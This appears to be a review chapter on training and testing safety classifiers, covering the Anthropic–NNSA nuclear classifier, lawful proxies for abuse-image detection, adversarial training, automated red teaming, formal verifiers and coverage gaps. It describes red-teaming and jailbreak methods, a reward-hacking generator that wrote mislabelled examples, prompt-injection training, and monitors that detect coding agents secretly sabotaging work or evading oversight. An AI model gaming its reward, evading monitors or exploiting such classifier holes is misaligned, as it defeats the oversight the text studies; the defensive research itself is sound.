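NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators that separate possible weapons development from ordinary talk about nuclear power, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. A company that keeps its server records private could similarly give an outside developer a list of warning signs of an unrecoverable deletion.

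Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of test prompts, some concerning and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle. The method resembles generation from a constitution, except that the people checking the labels knew the secrets. Because the test prompts were invented, Anthropic also didn't have to show its users' conversations to a government agency.

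The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged no harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first described the remaining 5.2% as harmless conversations that the classifier had flagged, then corrected this to harmful ones it had missed.

Since every error was a miss, these percentages imply that about $0.038/0.052$, or 73%, of the test prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts, so only about 80 were harmless, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 3%. Real traffic, by contrast, contains very few harmful conversations. Anthropic does not say whether the final figures came from new prompts or from ones it had already used to refine the classifier.

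### What real conversations added

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The test prompts had apparently included too few boundary examples of people discussing nuclear weapons for ordinary reasons. Anthropic could diagnose this gap by itself because the news is not secret.

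The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who were doing routine tests and did not know it was running. This is better evidence than a staged demonstration because they could not have tailored their prompts to it. But their prompts were deliberately concerning, which probably made them the easiest kind to catch, and Anthropic does not report how many they sent or how many the classifier missed.

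Once a classifier is deployed, its false alarms are easier to find than its misses. Staff can review flagged conversations and notice when the classifier was wrong. A missed conversation stays among the unflagged ones, and a reviewer without clearance who happened to read it might see nothing wrong.

### Whether the government's probing was thorough

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of the AI industry, raised a more basic objection in Wired in 2025. If the NNSA had probed a model that was never trained on sensitive nuclear material, the model could not have revealed any, so the result would not show that the probes were comprehensive. Khlaaf argued that a classifier based on that inconclusive result and on common nuclear knowledge would be inadequate.

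Her logic is sound. Suppose there are ten dangerous topics and the red team asks about six of them. A model that knows nothing about any of the ten will reveal nothing, whether the red team asks about six or all ten. To measure how thorough the probes are, someone would need to try them on a model known to contain information on every topic and count how many topics they uncover.

The NNSA could run such a test in a classified facility and make only the score public. The *Memorandum on Advancing the United States*, a 2024 national security directive, directed the agency to develop AI model tests that use restricted data.

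Anthropic disagreed with Khlaaf and told Wired that the classifier was an example of preparing for future risks. This is a reasonable answer to the suggestion that current models know too little to be dangerous, but it doesn't address whether the list of indicators is complete.

The indicators need not depend on anything Claude revealed. NNSA experts know how nuclear weapons work and could have listed the warning signs without using a chatbot. Anthropic says the red teaming informed the list, which leaves unclear how much came from the tests and how much from the experts' own knowledge.

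Khlaaf's premise is also open to question. Morland and Phillips both worked from public information, so a model might work out something restricted without having read anything restricted. Claude may therefore have been able to reveal more than its training data would suggest. But this possibility also makes the original tests less useful over time, because today's models are far more capable than those of 2024 and early 2025. Tests in which the older models revealed nothing are weak evidence about what a newer one could reveal.

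Khlaaf is therefore right that the red teaming cannot prove the list is complete, but her argument does not show that anything is missing. Outsiders have to trust the agency's expertise.

They also have to trust Anthropic's judgement about how many misses are acceptable. Anthropic concluded that its classifier "appears to strike the right balance", but there is no public standard for judging whether missing one harmful prompt in 19 is good enough. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues more broadly that because society has not agreed how much AI risk to tolerate, AI technologists have set the thresholds themselves.

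Smaller developers may also find it hard to get the same help. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool. Zhang and Henderson are less optimistic about relying on private contacts with government. They say such contacts may work for a handful of large companies, but they call for a clear process open to everyone.

### Splitting an illegal image into lawful parts

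Possessing examples of child sexual abuse material is a crime. UK law covers AI-generated images as well as photographs, so a developer cannot avoid the problem by generating synthetic examples. The equivalent of a helpful-only model may also become illegal, because the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence, not yet in force, of making or possessing a model adapted to produce such images. The maximum sentence is five years.

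Software can recognise known images without any training, by comparing files with a police database. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) describes a border scan of this kind that takes about 15 seconds. The national database holds millions of files, but the scan cannot detect an image that the police have never seen.

Detecting new images requires a classifier, and developers can build one by dividing the forbidden concept into parts they may lawfully study. One model learns to estimate age from ordinary photographs, and another learns to recognise sexual content from legal images of adults. A simple way to combine them is to multiply their estimates:

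$$\text{score}=p_{\text{child}}\times p_{\text{explicit}}$$

The score is high only when both estimates are high. Neither model has to train on an illegal image, but the method depends on each model working on images unlike those it was trained on.

Suppose each model catches 90% of the cases it should, and the system flags an image only when both models do. Together they catch 90% of violations if they always fail on the same images, but only 80% if they never do. But the developer measured those 90% rates on family photographs and legal pornography. Both rates could be lower on images that combine the two subjects, and the developer can't measure by how much with lawful test data.

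Even the lawful part of the task, detecting children in ordinary pictures, is difficult. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025) presents 10,000 captioned pictures, including drawings and pictures that show only part of a body. The best of three detectors found 75.3% of the children. An age estimator that relies on faces gets little information from a picture with no visible face.

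Scene recognition is another stand-in task. A model trained on lawful pictures to tell a bedroom from a kitchen, for instance, can help investigators group seized images by location. It cannot identify which images are illegal, but its training data are easy to obtain.

Other researchers use information about the illegal files rather than their contents. *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2020) describes classifiers that read file paths, which give the name of each file and the folders containing it. The paths come from real cases, so the classifiers can learn from actual violations without anyone sharing the images. This may help police search a seized hard drive, but it is of little use for checking an image generator, because a newly generated picture has no history of names and folders.

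### Testing against real material

Police forces and other authorised bodies hold real images and can help researchers test how well the stand-ins work. In *AttM-CNN* (2021), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Neurocomputing*, Gangwar, González-Castro and colleagues combined a pornography detector with a model that classifies people by age group. Their new training collections included two million pornographic images and 80,000 pictures labelled with apparent age. For the test, they mixed 5,000 real abuse images from police forces with a million images of adult pornography and a million non-pornographic ones.

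The combined detector was 92.72% accurate, and its recognition rate was more than 21% higher than that of NuDetective, an existing forensic tool. The researchers' ranking of images from most to least suspicious is more informative than the accuracy figure, because a detector that flagged nothing would be correct on about 99.75% of the whole collection. The top 8.5% of the ranking contained 80% of the abuse images.

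In a collection of just over two million images, the top 8.5% is about 170,000 images, including 4,000 of the 5,000 abuse images. An investigator searching that group would find one abuse image in about every 43, compared with one in 401 in a random order, and so would have far fewer images to look through. But a service that automatically blocked everything in the top 8.5% would block about 166,000 lawful images and still miss a fifth of the abuse images.

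Researchers can also send their software to the images. For *Detecting sexually explicit content* (2024), researchers ran their programs remotely on an isolated server holding images from a Polish service for reporting illegal content. The best classifier, which processed each whole image directly, was 90.17% accurate at recognising sexually explicit content. It reached this accuracy after the researchers added neutral pictures and adult pornography to its training data, so lawful examples helped even when restricted ones were also available for training.

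Real material can also show that a stand-in task has missed something important. Valois, Macedo and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Self-Supervised Learning for Scene Classification in Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, trained a model on lawful pictures of rooms. It reached 71.6% balanced accuracy on a lawful test. When experts from Brazil's Federal Police helped evaluate it on real abuse images, the researchers found a notable difference between the features of those images and those of standard scene collections, which more lawful test pictures from the same collections would not have revealed.

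These tests also need repeating as the material changes. According to the UK government's factsheet, the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove abuse images online, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385%, which implies 13 the year before. A test built from the 2024 discoveries would have contained almost no such videos.

### The law on testing image generators

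Testing an image generator creates another legal problem, because a tester who gets past its safeguards may produce an illegal image. Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were either legally blocked from such testing or faced significant legal risk. As a result, developers could not confirm that their safeguards worked.

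On 12 November 2025, the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) announced a plan to let ministers authorise AI developers and charities, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to carry out these tests. The bill then before Parliament already let ministers authorise some testing for child abuse images. According to Hanson's letter, the amendment extended this to other material, including extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and advice on grooming.

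The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), and the testing power came into force on 29 June. The power lets ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence against specified offences. The regulations can impose conditions, allow ministers to withdraw an authorisation, and make breaches punishable by a fine. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a minister confirmed that Parliament would have to approve the regulations. Testers have no protection under the new power until regulations are in force and ministers have authorised them individually.

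The Act is also narrower than developers of detectors might want. It covers work connected with testing whether a technology can create prohibited material, or was made or adapted to do so. It doesn't mention keeping the resulting images to train a classifier, so developers would probably still need lawful stand-ins for training. The Act allows testing but doesn't require it. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to go further.

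The government called the measure one of the first of its kind in the world, which suggests that few other countries offer developers a similar route.

### What cannot cross the barrier

The nuclear indicators come from people who know the secrets and must decide what to leave out. If a question looks dangerous only to someone who knows one of the omitted facts, Anthropic's staff would probably see it as ordinary, and so might the model that generated the test prompts and the classifier itself. Developers of image detectors, by contrast, know what the law forbids, but they train the parts separately and may miss features that appear only when those parts occur together.

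The public evidence is stronger for the image detectors than for the nuclear classifier, because researchers have tested some of them on real violations. The nuclear classifier's published figures come from invented prompts based on the NNSA's examples, so a topic missing from those examples could be missing from the test too. The agency could test for such gaps by writing a second set of prompts that Anthropic never sees, running the classifier on them in a secure facility and publishing the miss rate.

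A developer cannot work out what to fix from a miss rate alone. If police report that a detector missed a fifth of their images, the developer cannot look at those images to find out why. An authorised body could describe the failures in terms that are legal to share, such as poor lighting or a type of room missing from the training data. The developer could then collect lawful pictures with the same features, and the authorised body could run the test again.

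## Searching for violations with red teams and verifiers

Most of the methods so far supply examples before anyone knows where the constraint will go wrong. In *adversarial training*, the developer first trains the constraint, then searches for cases it gets wrong, gets correct labels for them and retrains with those cases added to the training data. The developer then repeats the search on the new version.

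Suppose the server agent's constraint blocks a deletion when the latest backup is more than 24 hours old, but the true limit is 10 hours. The error would rarely show up in ordinary logs, because most backups in them are recent. A person who can query the constraint would try older and older backups, notice that it permits a deletion when the latest backup is 20 hours old, and have an example of a violation within minutes.

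Searching finds new examples mostly where the current constraint is wrong, but those examples don't show how common any case is in ordinary use. A developer who finds ten missed violations in a day of searching can't tell whether ordinary use would produce one an hour or one a century.

### A classifier that must catch every injury

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried the loop on a rule that people can easily apply but nobody can write as code. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. Injury included any harm at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death.

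The researchers trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets of fan fiction, then ran three rounds of attacks. In the first, contractors wrote snippets that they believed contained an injury but that the classifier scored as safe, which produced 1,492 training examples. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these attacks, and the researchers kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier scored as safe. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements, ranked by how far each would lower it. This added 4,904 examples. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier, removing one ordinary snippet for each example added to keep the amount of data the same.

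The researchers had the classifier reject any continuation it rated more than about 0.2% likely to contain an injury. This blocked roughly a quarter of harmless continuations, but the story model could propose others, and human raters found almost no loss of quality. A server agent with only one correct command to run could not replace a blocked command so easily.

Contractors then attacked the first and last classifiers, with and without the tool. The researchers also tested both classifiers on 100,033 ordinary snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury.

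| | Before the attacks | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a miss, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a miss, without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Misses among ordinary snippets | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| False alarms among ordinary snippets | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Adversarial training doubled the time an attacker needed and left the ordinary error rates about the same. But the test on ordinary snippets had only two misses, too few to detect even a halving of the miss rate.

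The same figures show that searching is much faster than sampling. Random testing found one miss per 50,000 snippets. At ten seconds per label, finding one miss that way would take about 139 hours, compared with 13 minutes for a contractor using the tool.

### The researchers' second thoughts

Four months later, in September 2022, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* was much less favourable. The project had aimed for a classifier that never failed as far as anyone could tell, and it "fell well short of that target". Random sampling still turned up failures, and adversarial training had not made them rarer. In about 40 minutes, one researcher used the tool to write a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies at once. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

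This is partly because contractors had to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote borderline cases, such as a remark implying that somebody's throat had been cut the day before. Labellers marked only 62% of the training examples from the tool-assisted round as injurious. Few of the examples contained blatant injuries disguised well enough to fool the classifier, so it had little chance to learn to catch them.

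Redwood Research also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. Contractors tended to find a trick and repeat it, and the researchers updated the classifier only once during the tool-assisted round. A classifier that has learned to flag oddly worded text will catch more oddly worded attacks without getting any better at recognising injuries. More frequent updates would have made each trick stop working sooner, so the contractors would have had to find new ones.

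The classifier may also have been too small for the task. At an ordinary cutoff of 50%, it judged more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted examples to be harmless, although most were not. So the project doesn't prove that adversarial training fails, and Redwood Research made no such claim. But it shows that attackers can still find plenty of failures even when each one takes them twice as long. At 26 minutes each, one contractor could find about 18 in an eight-hour day.

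### Language models as attackers

People are slow and expensive attackers. Red-teaming Constitutional Classifiers, for example, took thousands of hours. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the whole search in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. The first model wrote half a million questions from a prompt that only asked for a list of questions to ask someone. The classifier judged 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) offensive.

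The researchers then tried to raise that rate by showing the question writer examples of questions that had worked, fine-tuning it on them, or training it by reinforcement learning with a reward for each offensive answer. Reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40%, but 78% of the resulting questions contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible often drew an offensive answer. Penalising the question writer for drifting too far from its original behaviour kept the questions more varied but lowered the rate. For a developer collecting violation examples, thousands of versions of one question may be little more useful than a few dozen.

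In a collection of questions written by paid human attackers, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those the model wrote from the simple prompt. The model was therefore better at finding inoffensive questions that drew offensive replies from the chatbot.

### A judge with the same blind spot

The classifier in this experiment limits what the search can find. Perez and colleagues warn that a flawed one may overlook whole types of failure. The limitation is more serious when the aim is to improve the classifier itself. Let $C$ be the constraint under attack and $J$ the judge that labels what the search turns up. The search yields a new miss only when

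$$C(x)=\text{permitted}\quad\text{and}\quad J(x)=\text{violation}$$

If $J$ is the same model as $C$, no case satisfies both conditions. If $J$ is a different model with the same blind spot, the search may find many misses, but none in that blind spot. Suppose an attacker proposes a deletion like the one at PocketOS, where the backups shared a volume with the data. A judge that checks only whether backups exist will mark the deletion as permitted, and the example will enter the training set with the wrong label.

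Ziegler and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to replace their contractors with a language model. They reasoned that if a model could identify snippets containing injuries more accurately than their best classifier, they could use that ability to build a better classifier. They trained two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarded an attacker for text on which the two disagreed. The disagreements were often false alarms by one classifier rather than misses by the other, and the attacker's output became repetitive.

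The argument is weaker when the judge has advantages that the deployed constraint lacks. A guard classifier has to answer in a fraction of a second, while a judge can reason for minutes, consult other records or ask a person. Training can then transfer some of the judge's ability to the faster classifier. But the search still cannot reveal the errors that the judge makes despite these advantages.

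### Keeping the label of the original

A developer does not need a judge when starting from examples that already have labels. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, started with about two million labelled texts, 81% of them in English. A generator rewrote each text in a chosen language, and the rewrite kept the original label. A small guard classifier then classified the rewrites. The researchers added the ones it got wrong to its training data and trained the generator to produce more like them.

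The resulting classifier, with half a billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 74.9 on six English benchmarks, while a version of Llama Guard 16 times its size averaged 63.4. The loop helped most in Spanish and German, where original examples were scarce.

Deng and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of the loop converges to an equilibrium, where neither side can improve by changing its strategy alone. They overstate this result by taking it to mean that the classifier does its best against all possible harmful inputs. The generator only rewrites existing texts and is penalised for straying from its original behaviour, so if no original text concerns a certain kind of harm, the loop can reach equilibrium without covering it.

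Rewriting a text can also change whether it is harmful, which makes its original label wrong. A search for the classifier's mistakes tends to select these texts, because a correct judgment of them disagrees with the label. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 rewrites have the wrong label, and the classifier misjudges 5% of all texts. It makes 49 real mistakes on the other 980, and its correct judgments of 19 of the 20 mislabeled texts also look like mistakes. So 19 of the 68 examples added to the training data, or 28%, have the wrong label. If the classifier's error rate falls to 1%, that share rises to about two-thirds. Filtering, which Deng and colleagues used, can reduce the share but has to become stricter as the classifier improves.

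The injury experiment suggests that such changes are common. People labelled 46% of the handwritten training examples as injurious but only 21% of the paraphrases, so paraphrasing seems to have removed many of the injuries. The researchers had kept only paraphrases that the classifier accepted, which favoured those that no longer described an injury.

### A generator that cheated

Reinforcement learning can turn a generator's occasional labelling errors into a consistent strategy. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan et al., 2025) describes a training loop built at Apple for a guard classifier with 300 million parameters. The researchers asked a generator for either a safe or an unsafe request and rewarded it more the further the classifier's prediction was from the requested label. The generator soon learned to write unsafe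 text when asked for safe text, and vice versa. The classifier often labelled these examples correctly, but the reward counted its answers as errors.

Training on the output made the classifier worse on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real conversations with a chatbot.

| Training data | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|
| Cleaned public datasets | 0.686 |
| With examples from a fine-tuned generator | 0.572 |
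| After one round of reinforcement learning | 0.566 |
| After two rounds | 0.470 |

The fine-tuned generator, which had learned from difficult examples without a reward, did help on three other benchmarks. When choosing those examples, Ilin and colleagues had discarded the 20% on which the classifier did worst, since many were probably errors. The reward in the later rounds favoured examples of the kind they had discarded. *CHILLGuard* (2026) describes a three-round loop for a Chinese-language classifier. The loop sorts generated examples using both a quality score and the classifier's answer, so it can separate hard examples from bad ones.

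### Checking what the attack did

When a constraint governs an agent's actions, a program can label each attack a success or failure by its result. *CoER* (2026) applies this to *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads during a job. It trains an attacker and a defender together, and after each run a verifier checks whether the attack succeeded and whether the defender finished the job. The defender scores 1 for finishing safely, −0.2 for resisting the attack without finishing, and −1 if the attack succeeds, even if the job is finished. Refusing everything therefore earns less than working safely. Each side also trains against older versions of the other, so the defender keeps practising against earlier attacks.

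For the server agent, the matching check is the restore test in a disposable copy of the system, which can catch a danger nobody had thought of. Checking results is the most promising way around a shared blind spot, but it works only for violations that leave a trace a program can test for, so it can't catch a threat or an injury in a story.

Even with reliable labels, the loop may stop making progress. In *FORK* (2026), researchers updated an attacker and a guardrail in turn, four times each. After its second update, the guardrail had cut the attackers' average success rate by 64 percentage points compared with no guardrail. Later updates brought no overall improvement, and attackers given five attempts still succeeded about a third of the time. Each new attacker did slightly better than the last against the current guardrail, but only by one to three cases out of about 65. These were all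 training cases, so results on new cases could be worse.

### Searching by proof

Red teaming can show that a constraint fails, but a red team that finds nothing may have looked in the wrong places. A *verifier* is a program that checks every possible case at once by reasoning about formulas. It either proves that a learned safety function is correct or returns a *counterexample*, a case where the function breaks a required condition. The developer then adds the counterexample to the training data, retrains the function, and runs the verifier again.

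Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, used this loop to train *barrier certificates*. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ that separates the states where a system may start from the states it must never reach. It has to satisfy three conditions:

- $B(x)\le 0$ in every starting state
- $B(x)>0$ in every unsafe state
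- $\dot B(x)<0$ wherever $B(x)=0$, where $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes as the system moves

If $B$ starts at or below zero, it can then never become positive, so the system never becomes unsafe. The published version of the third condition also allows $\dot B(x)=0$, which makes it slightly too weak. A point moving steadily from −1 to 1 satisfies that version with $B=x^3$, yet $B$ goes from negative to positive.

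Suppose a car is braking towards a wall and losing 5 metres per second of speed every second. It starts at least 100 metres away, at no more than 20 metres per second. Let $d$ be its distance from the wall and $v$ its speed, and let the learner look for a certificate of the form

$$B=cv-d$$

$B$ is at or below zero when the wall is at least $c$ seconds away at the current speed. Since $d$ shrinks at rate $v$ and $v$ shrinks at rate 5, $\dot B=v-5c$.

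The learner has samples at speeds of 5 and 10, and tries $c=3$. The third condition holds at both, because $\dot B$ is −10 and −5. The verifier then searches for any speed up to 20 that breaks the condition, and returns a car travelling at 18 metres per second, 54 metres from the wall, where $B=0$ but $\dot B=3$. With this point added to the samples, $c$ must be more than 3.6, and the learner tries 4.5. The third condition now fails only at speeds of 22.5 or more, which the car never reaches. The first condition holds because $4.5\times20-100$ is negative, and the second because $B$ is positive for any car still moving when it reaches the wall, so the verifier certifies infinitely many states after one counterexample.

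The car in the counterexample would not have crashed, since it needs only 32.4 metres to stop. The counterexample exposed a fault in the proposed certificate, and the correction came from the formulas and did not require an accident or a human judge.

### What the verifier needs to know

Real certificates are neural networks, so finding a good candidate is harder than choosing one number. Peruffo and colleagues found that their network stopped improving once the samples barely met the conditions, so it was easy to refute. Training could also reduce the error by moving the line where $B=0$ away from all the samples, so that none tested the third condition. They changed the training to reward meeting the conditions by a margin and to keep samples near that line. Their loop was up to 100 times faster than earlier methods and needed up to 1,000 times fewer samples, although it may never find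 a valid certificate.

Later work changes how the learner uses the verifier. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) describes adding several training points near each counterexample, so that the network corrects the neighbourhood and not just one point. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) removes the loop by building the check into the training error, so that the certificate is valid when the error reaches zero.

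Counterexamples can also provide information that safe demonstrations lack. Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, simulated an agent that learned to cross a grid from 10,000 demonstrations, none of which entered an unsafe cell. The agent inferred what the expert valued but not what the expert avoided, and had an 82.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps. The expert's strategy had a 24.6% chance, so the demonstrations must have included only its safe runs.

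Zhou and Li then added a verifier that calculated this probability exactly. Whenever it exceeded a set limit, the verifier returned a group of routes that together broke the limit, and the learner moved away from those routes while still imitating the expert. The agent's risk fell to 19.0% with a limit of 20%, and to 4.2%, far below the expert's, with a limit of 5%.

In all these cases, someone had to supply a formula for the unsafe states and a mathematical model of how the system moves. If the model is wrong, the proof may not hold for the real system. For example, if ice cut the car's braking to 1.5 metres per second every second, the car would need 133 metres to stop from full speed and could hit the wall despite its certificate. Verification therefore suits rules where the failure is easy to define but the states that lead to it are hard to recognise. It helps less with rules such as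 "make no threats", where nobody can write a formula for the failure.

### Holes in three toxicity classifiers

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to apply proof to guard classifiers. They lacked a definition of harm, so they used a region inside the classifier instead. Such a classifier turns a text into a long list of numbers $x$, and its last layer converts them into a score, $\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$, where $\sigma$ is an increasing function that keeps the score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained three toxicity classifiers from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They passed 10,000 harmful texts through each and drew a box around the resulting points, rotated to fit them tightly. The classifier should flag every point in the box.

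A verifier can check this with one calculation, because the lowest score in a box is always at a corner. If the box runs from $l_i$ to $u_i$ along axis $i$, the lowest value before applying $\sigma$ is

$$z_{\min}=\sum_i\min(w_il_i,\ w_iu_i)+b$$

With weights of 2 and −1, $b=0$, and a box from 1 to 3 on the first axis and 0 to 4 on the second, the lowest-scoring corner is (1, 4), where $z_{\min}$ is −2 and the score is about 0.12. If the threshold is 0.5, the box has a hole because this corner scores below it.

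The researchers found a hole in every box they tested, with all three classifiers, at both thresholds, and whether they used a single box or a set of smaller ones.

A hole does not show that any harmful text can get through. The worst corner combines the most favourable extreme on every axis, and there may be no text that produces that combination. Nobody can check, because there is no way to turn the point back into words. A box can also contain harmless texts, for which a low score is correct. By the study's figures, at least 44% of harmless test texts fell inside the single box for GPT-2.

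However, the classifiers also missed some actual texts. When Kezins and colleagues ran them on the 10,000 texts used to draw the boxes, several texts scored far below the thresholds, with lows of 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama. These misses are stronger evidence of failure than the holes, and finding them required no proof. They also make the result for single boxes unsurprising, since any box drawn around a missed text must contain a hole. The smaller boxes may leave these texts out, so the misses don't guarantee that those boxes contain holes.

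The researchers also replaced the boxes with bell-shaped distributions and estimated how much of each distribution the classifier would flag. At a threshold chosen to balance the two kinds of error, the estimates were 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Llama's distribution was probably a poor description of harmful text, because Llama had caught all 100 harmful texts in an ordinary test, which would be almost impossible if it missed one in five. A lower threshold raised BERT's estimate to 100%, but BERT then also flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts.

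Unlike the braking car, a hole makes a poor training example. Nobody can read it to decide whether it represents harm, and retraining the last layer to flag it might only block more harmless text. A box without holes would still certify only the last layer, and only for the kinds of harm among the 10,000 texts. A classifier could therefore pass even if those texts included no requests for help with a weapon.

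## How gaps in coverage show up and how they are measured

A learned constraint tends to miss kinds of violation, and block kinds of permitted behaviour, that its training examples left out. A test set with the same gaps won't reveal either error, so researchers test constraints on material that the training examples didn't cover, such as another subject, another language or a later month.

### A kind of harm missing from training

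A company might have thousands of examples of people asking a chatbot for help with hacking, but none of an agent sabotaging its employer's code. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) measured how much such examples help. Martin and Roger trained Qwen3 models to answer a single yes-or-no question, such as whether a conversation sought help with a cyberattack. They then gave the models records of coding agents and asked whether each agent had secretly done something nobody requested.

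Training on hacking conversations alone gave 75% of the improvement that came from training on agent records. Chemical weapons conversations and film reviews, which have less in common with the agent records, helped less. Adding hacking conversations to a small set of agent records also improved the results, even at 14 conversations per record.

This is encouraging, but the question given to the models listed the behaviour to look for, including side tasks, sabotage and evading oversight. The instructions therefore described the harm even though the training examples did not include it. The 75% figure does not apply to a harm that nobody has thought of, because neither the instructions nor the examples would cover it.

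Training on one rule can also make a model worse at following another. After a model had learned to flag harmful conversations, Martin and Roger asked it whether the user was French. It kept answering yes when the conversation was harmful, although it had answered correctly before training. A developer who rewrites a rule to close a gap may therefore find that the model still applies the old rule to cases that look familiar. Further training on general instructions largely fixed the problem in the experiment, but slightly reduced accuracy on the original task.

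### The same harm in another language or style

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models as guard classifiers in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Models were scored by AUPRC, which is high when a detector catches most violations with few false alarms and reaches 100 for a perfect detector. On prompts translated from English benchmarks and corrected by fluent speakers, the average score was 5.7 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English. The drop was 15.5 points for the smallest PolyGuard model and 2.6 for GPT-4o. Tamil and Burmese were the hardest languages.

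Missing cultural knowledge seemed to matter more than language. Another part of the benchmark asks for content that encourages people to do things they should not do in a particular country. Even when both sets of prompts were in English, average scores on this part were about 36 points lower than on the general prompts.

Some of that drop comes from the scoring. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the share of violations in the test, so any given detector scores lower when violations are rarer. In the cultural test, annotators marked many prompts as "sensitive", and the researchers counted these as safe, which lowered the share of violations. When they tested the guards on chatbot answers, they counted sensitive ones as harmful, and the drop was 21 points.

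Tasawong and colleagues also tried telling models to consider local norms. A model trained on a large amount of Southeast Asian text gained 7.3 points on cultural prompts in the region's languages, but GPT-4o lost 1.5. Such an instruction can only help if the model already knows the local norms.

A change of style can cause a gap in coverage even within one language. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) describes a Polish classifier trained mostly on statements, such as hateful posts. People who misuse a chatbot usually give it commands, such as "devise a strategy". On held-out text similar to the training data, an early version gave crime-related text an average crime probability of 0.83. On a benchmark of commands, the average was 0.19. With a cutoff of 0.5, it must have missed at least 62% of the commands, because an average of 0.19 allows no more than 38% to score 0.5 or higher.

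A lower cutoff can fix part of this problem. For sexual content and self-harm, the probabilities also fell sharply, but the classifier still ranked violations above other text, with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.94. For crime the AUROC was only 0.72, which suggests the classifier had also become worse at telling crime from other text. That figure is uncertain because the benchmark has only 15 prompts that do not involve crime.

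Górski and colleagues then added 340 generated crime requests, written as commands, to the training data. The average probability rose towards 0.55, and the F1 for crime rose from 0.675 to 0.985. The higher F1 is weak evidence of improvement because 505 of the benchmark's 520 prompts involve crime, so a classifier that flagged every prompt would also score 0.985. Better evidence comes from a later version of the classifier, whose average F1 over five categories fell from 0.633 to 0.472 when the researchers removed all the generated examples.

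### Attacks that change over time

A constraint with good coverage today can lose it through *drift*, a gradual change in the cases it has to cover. Measuring drift requires examples with dates. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) built a dated collection covering February to December 2023, mainly from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people voted on jailbreak prompts. For each day, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks, favouring either the most popular prompts or those gaining votes fastest, and combined them with harmful requests. Adding jailbreaks from other forums brought the total to about 3,900 attacks. The collection also included 19,650 harmless queries from logs of real chatbot use.

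A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. When it was retrained every week, using its own classifications of new prompts as labels, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole test period at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, compared with 95.8% without retraining. Using labels from people gave no further improvement.

Retraining a jailbreak detector on its own verdicts works when attacks change slowly, because the detector still recognises a slightly altered jailbreak, and training on that example prepares it for the next alteration. The detector must also be accurate before it starts labelling its own training data. When people labelled only the first week of data, the retrained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false alarm rate, slightly fewer than the 98.0% caught without retraining, because its early mistakes had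 become training labels.

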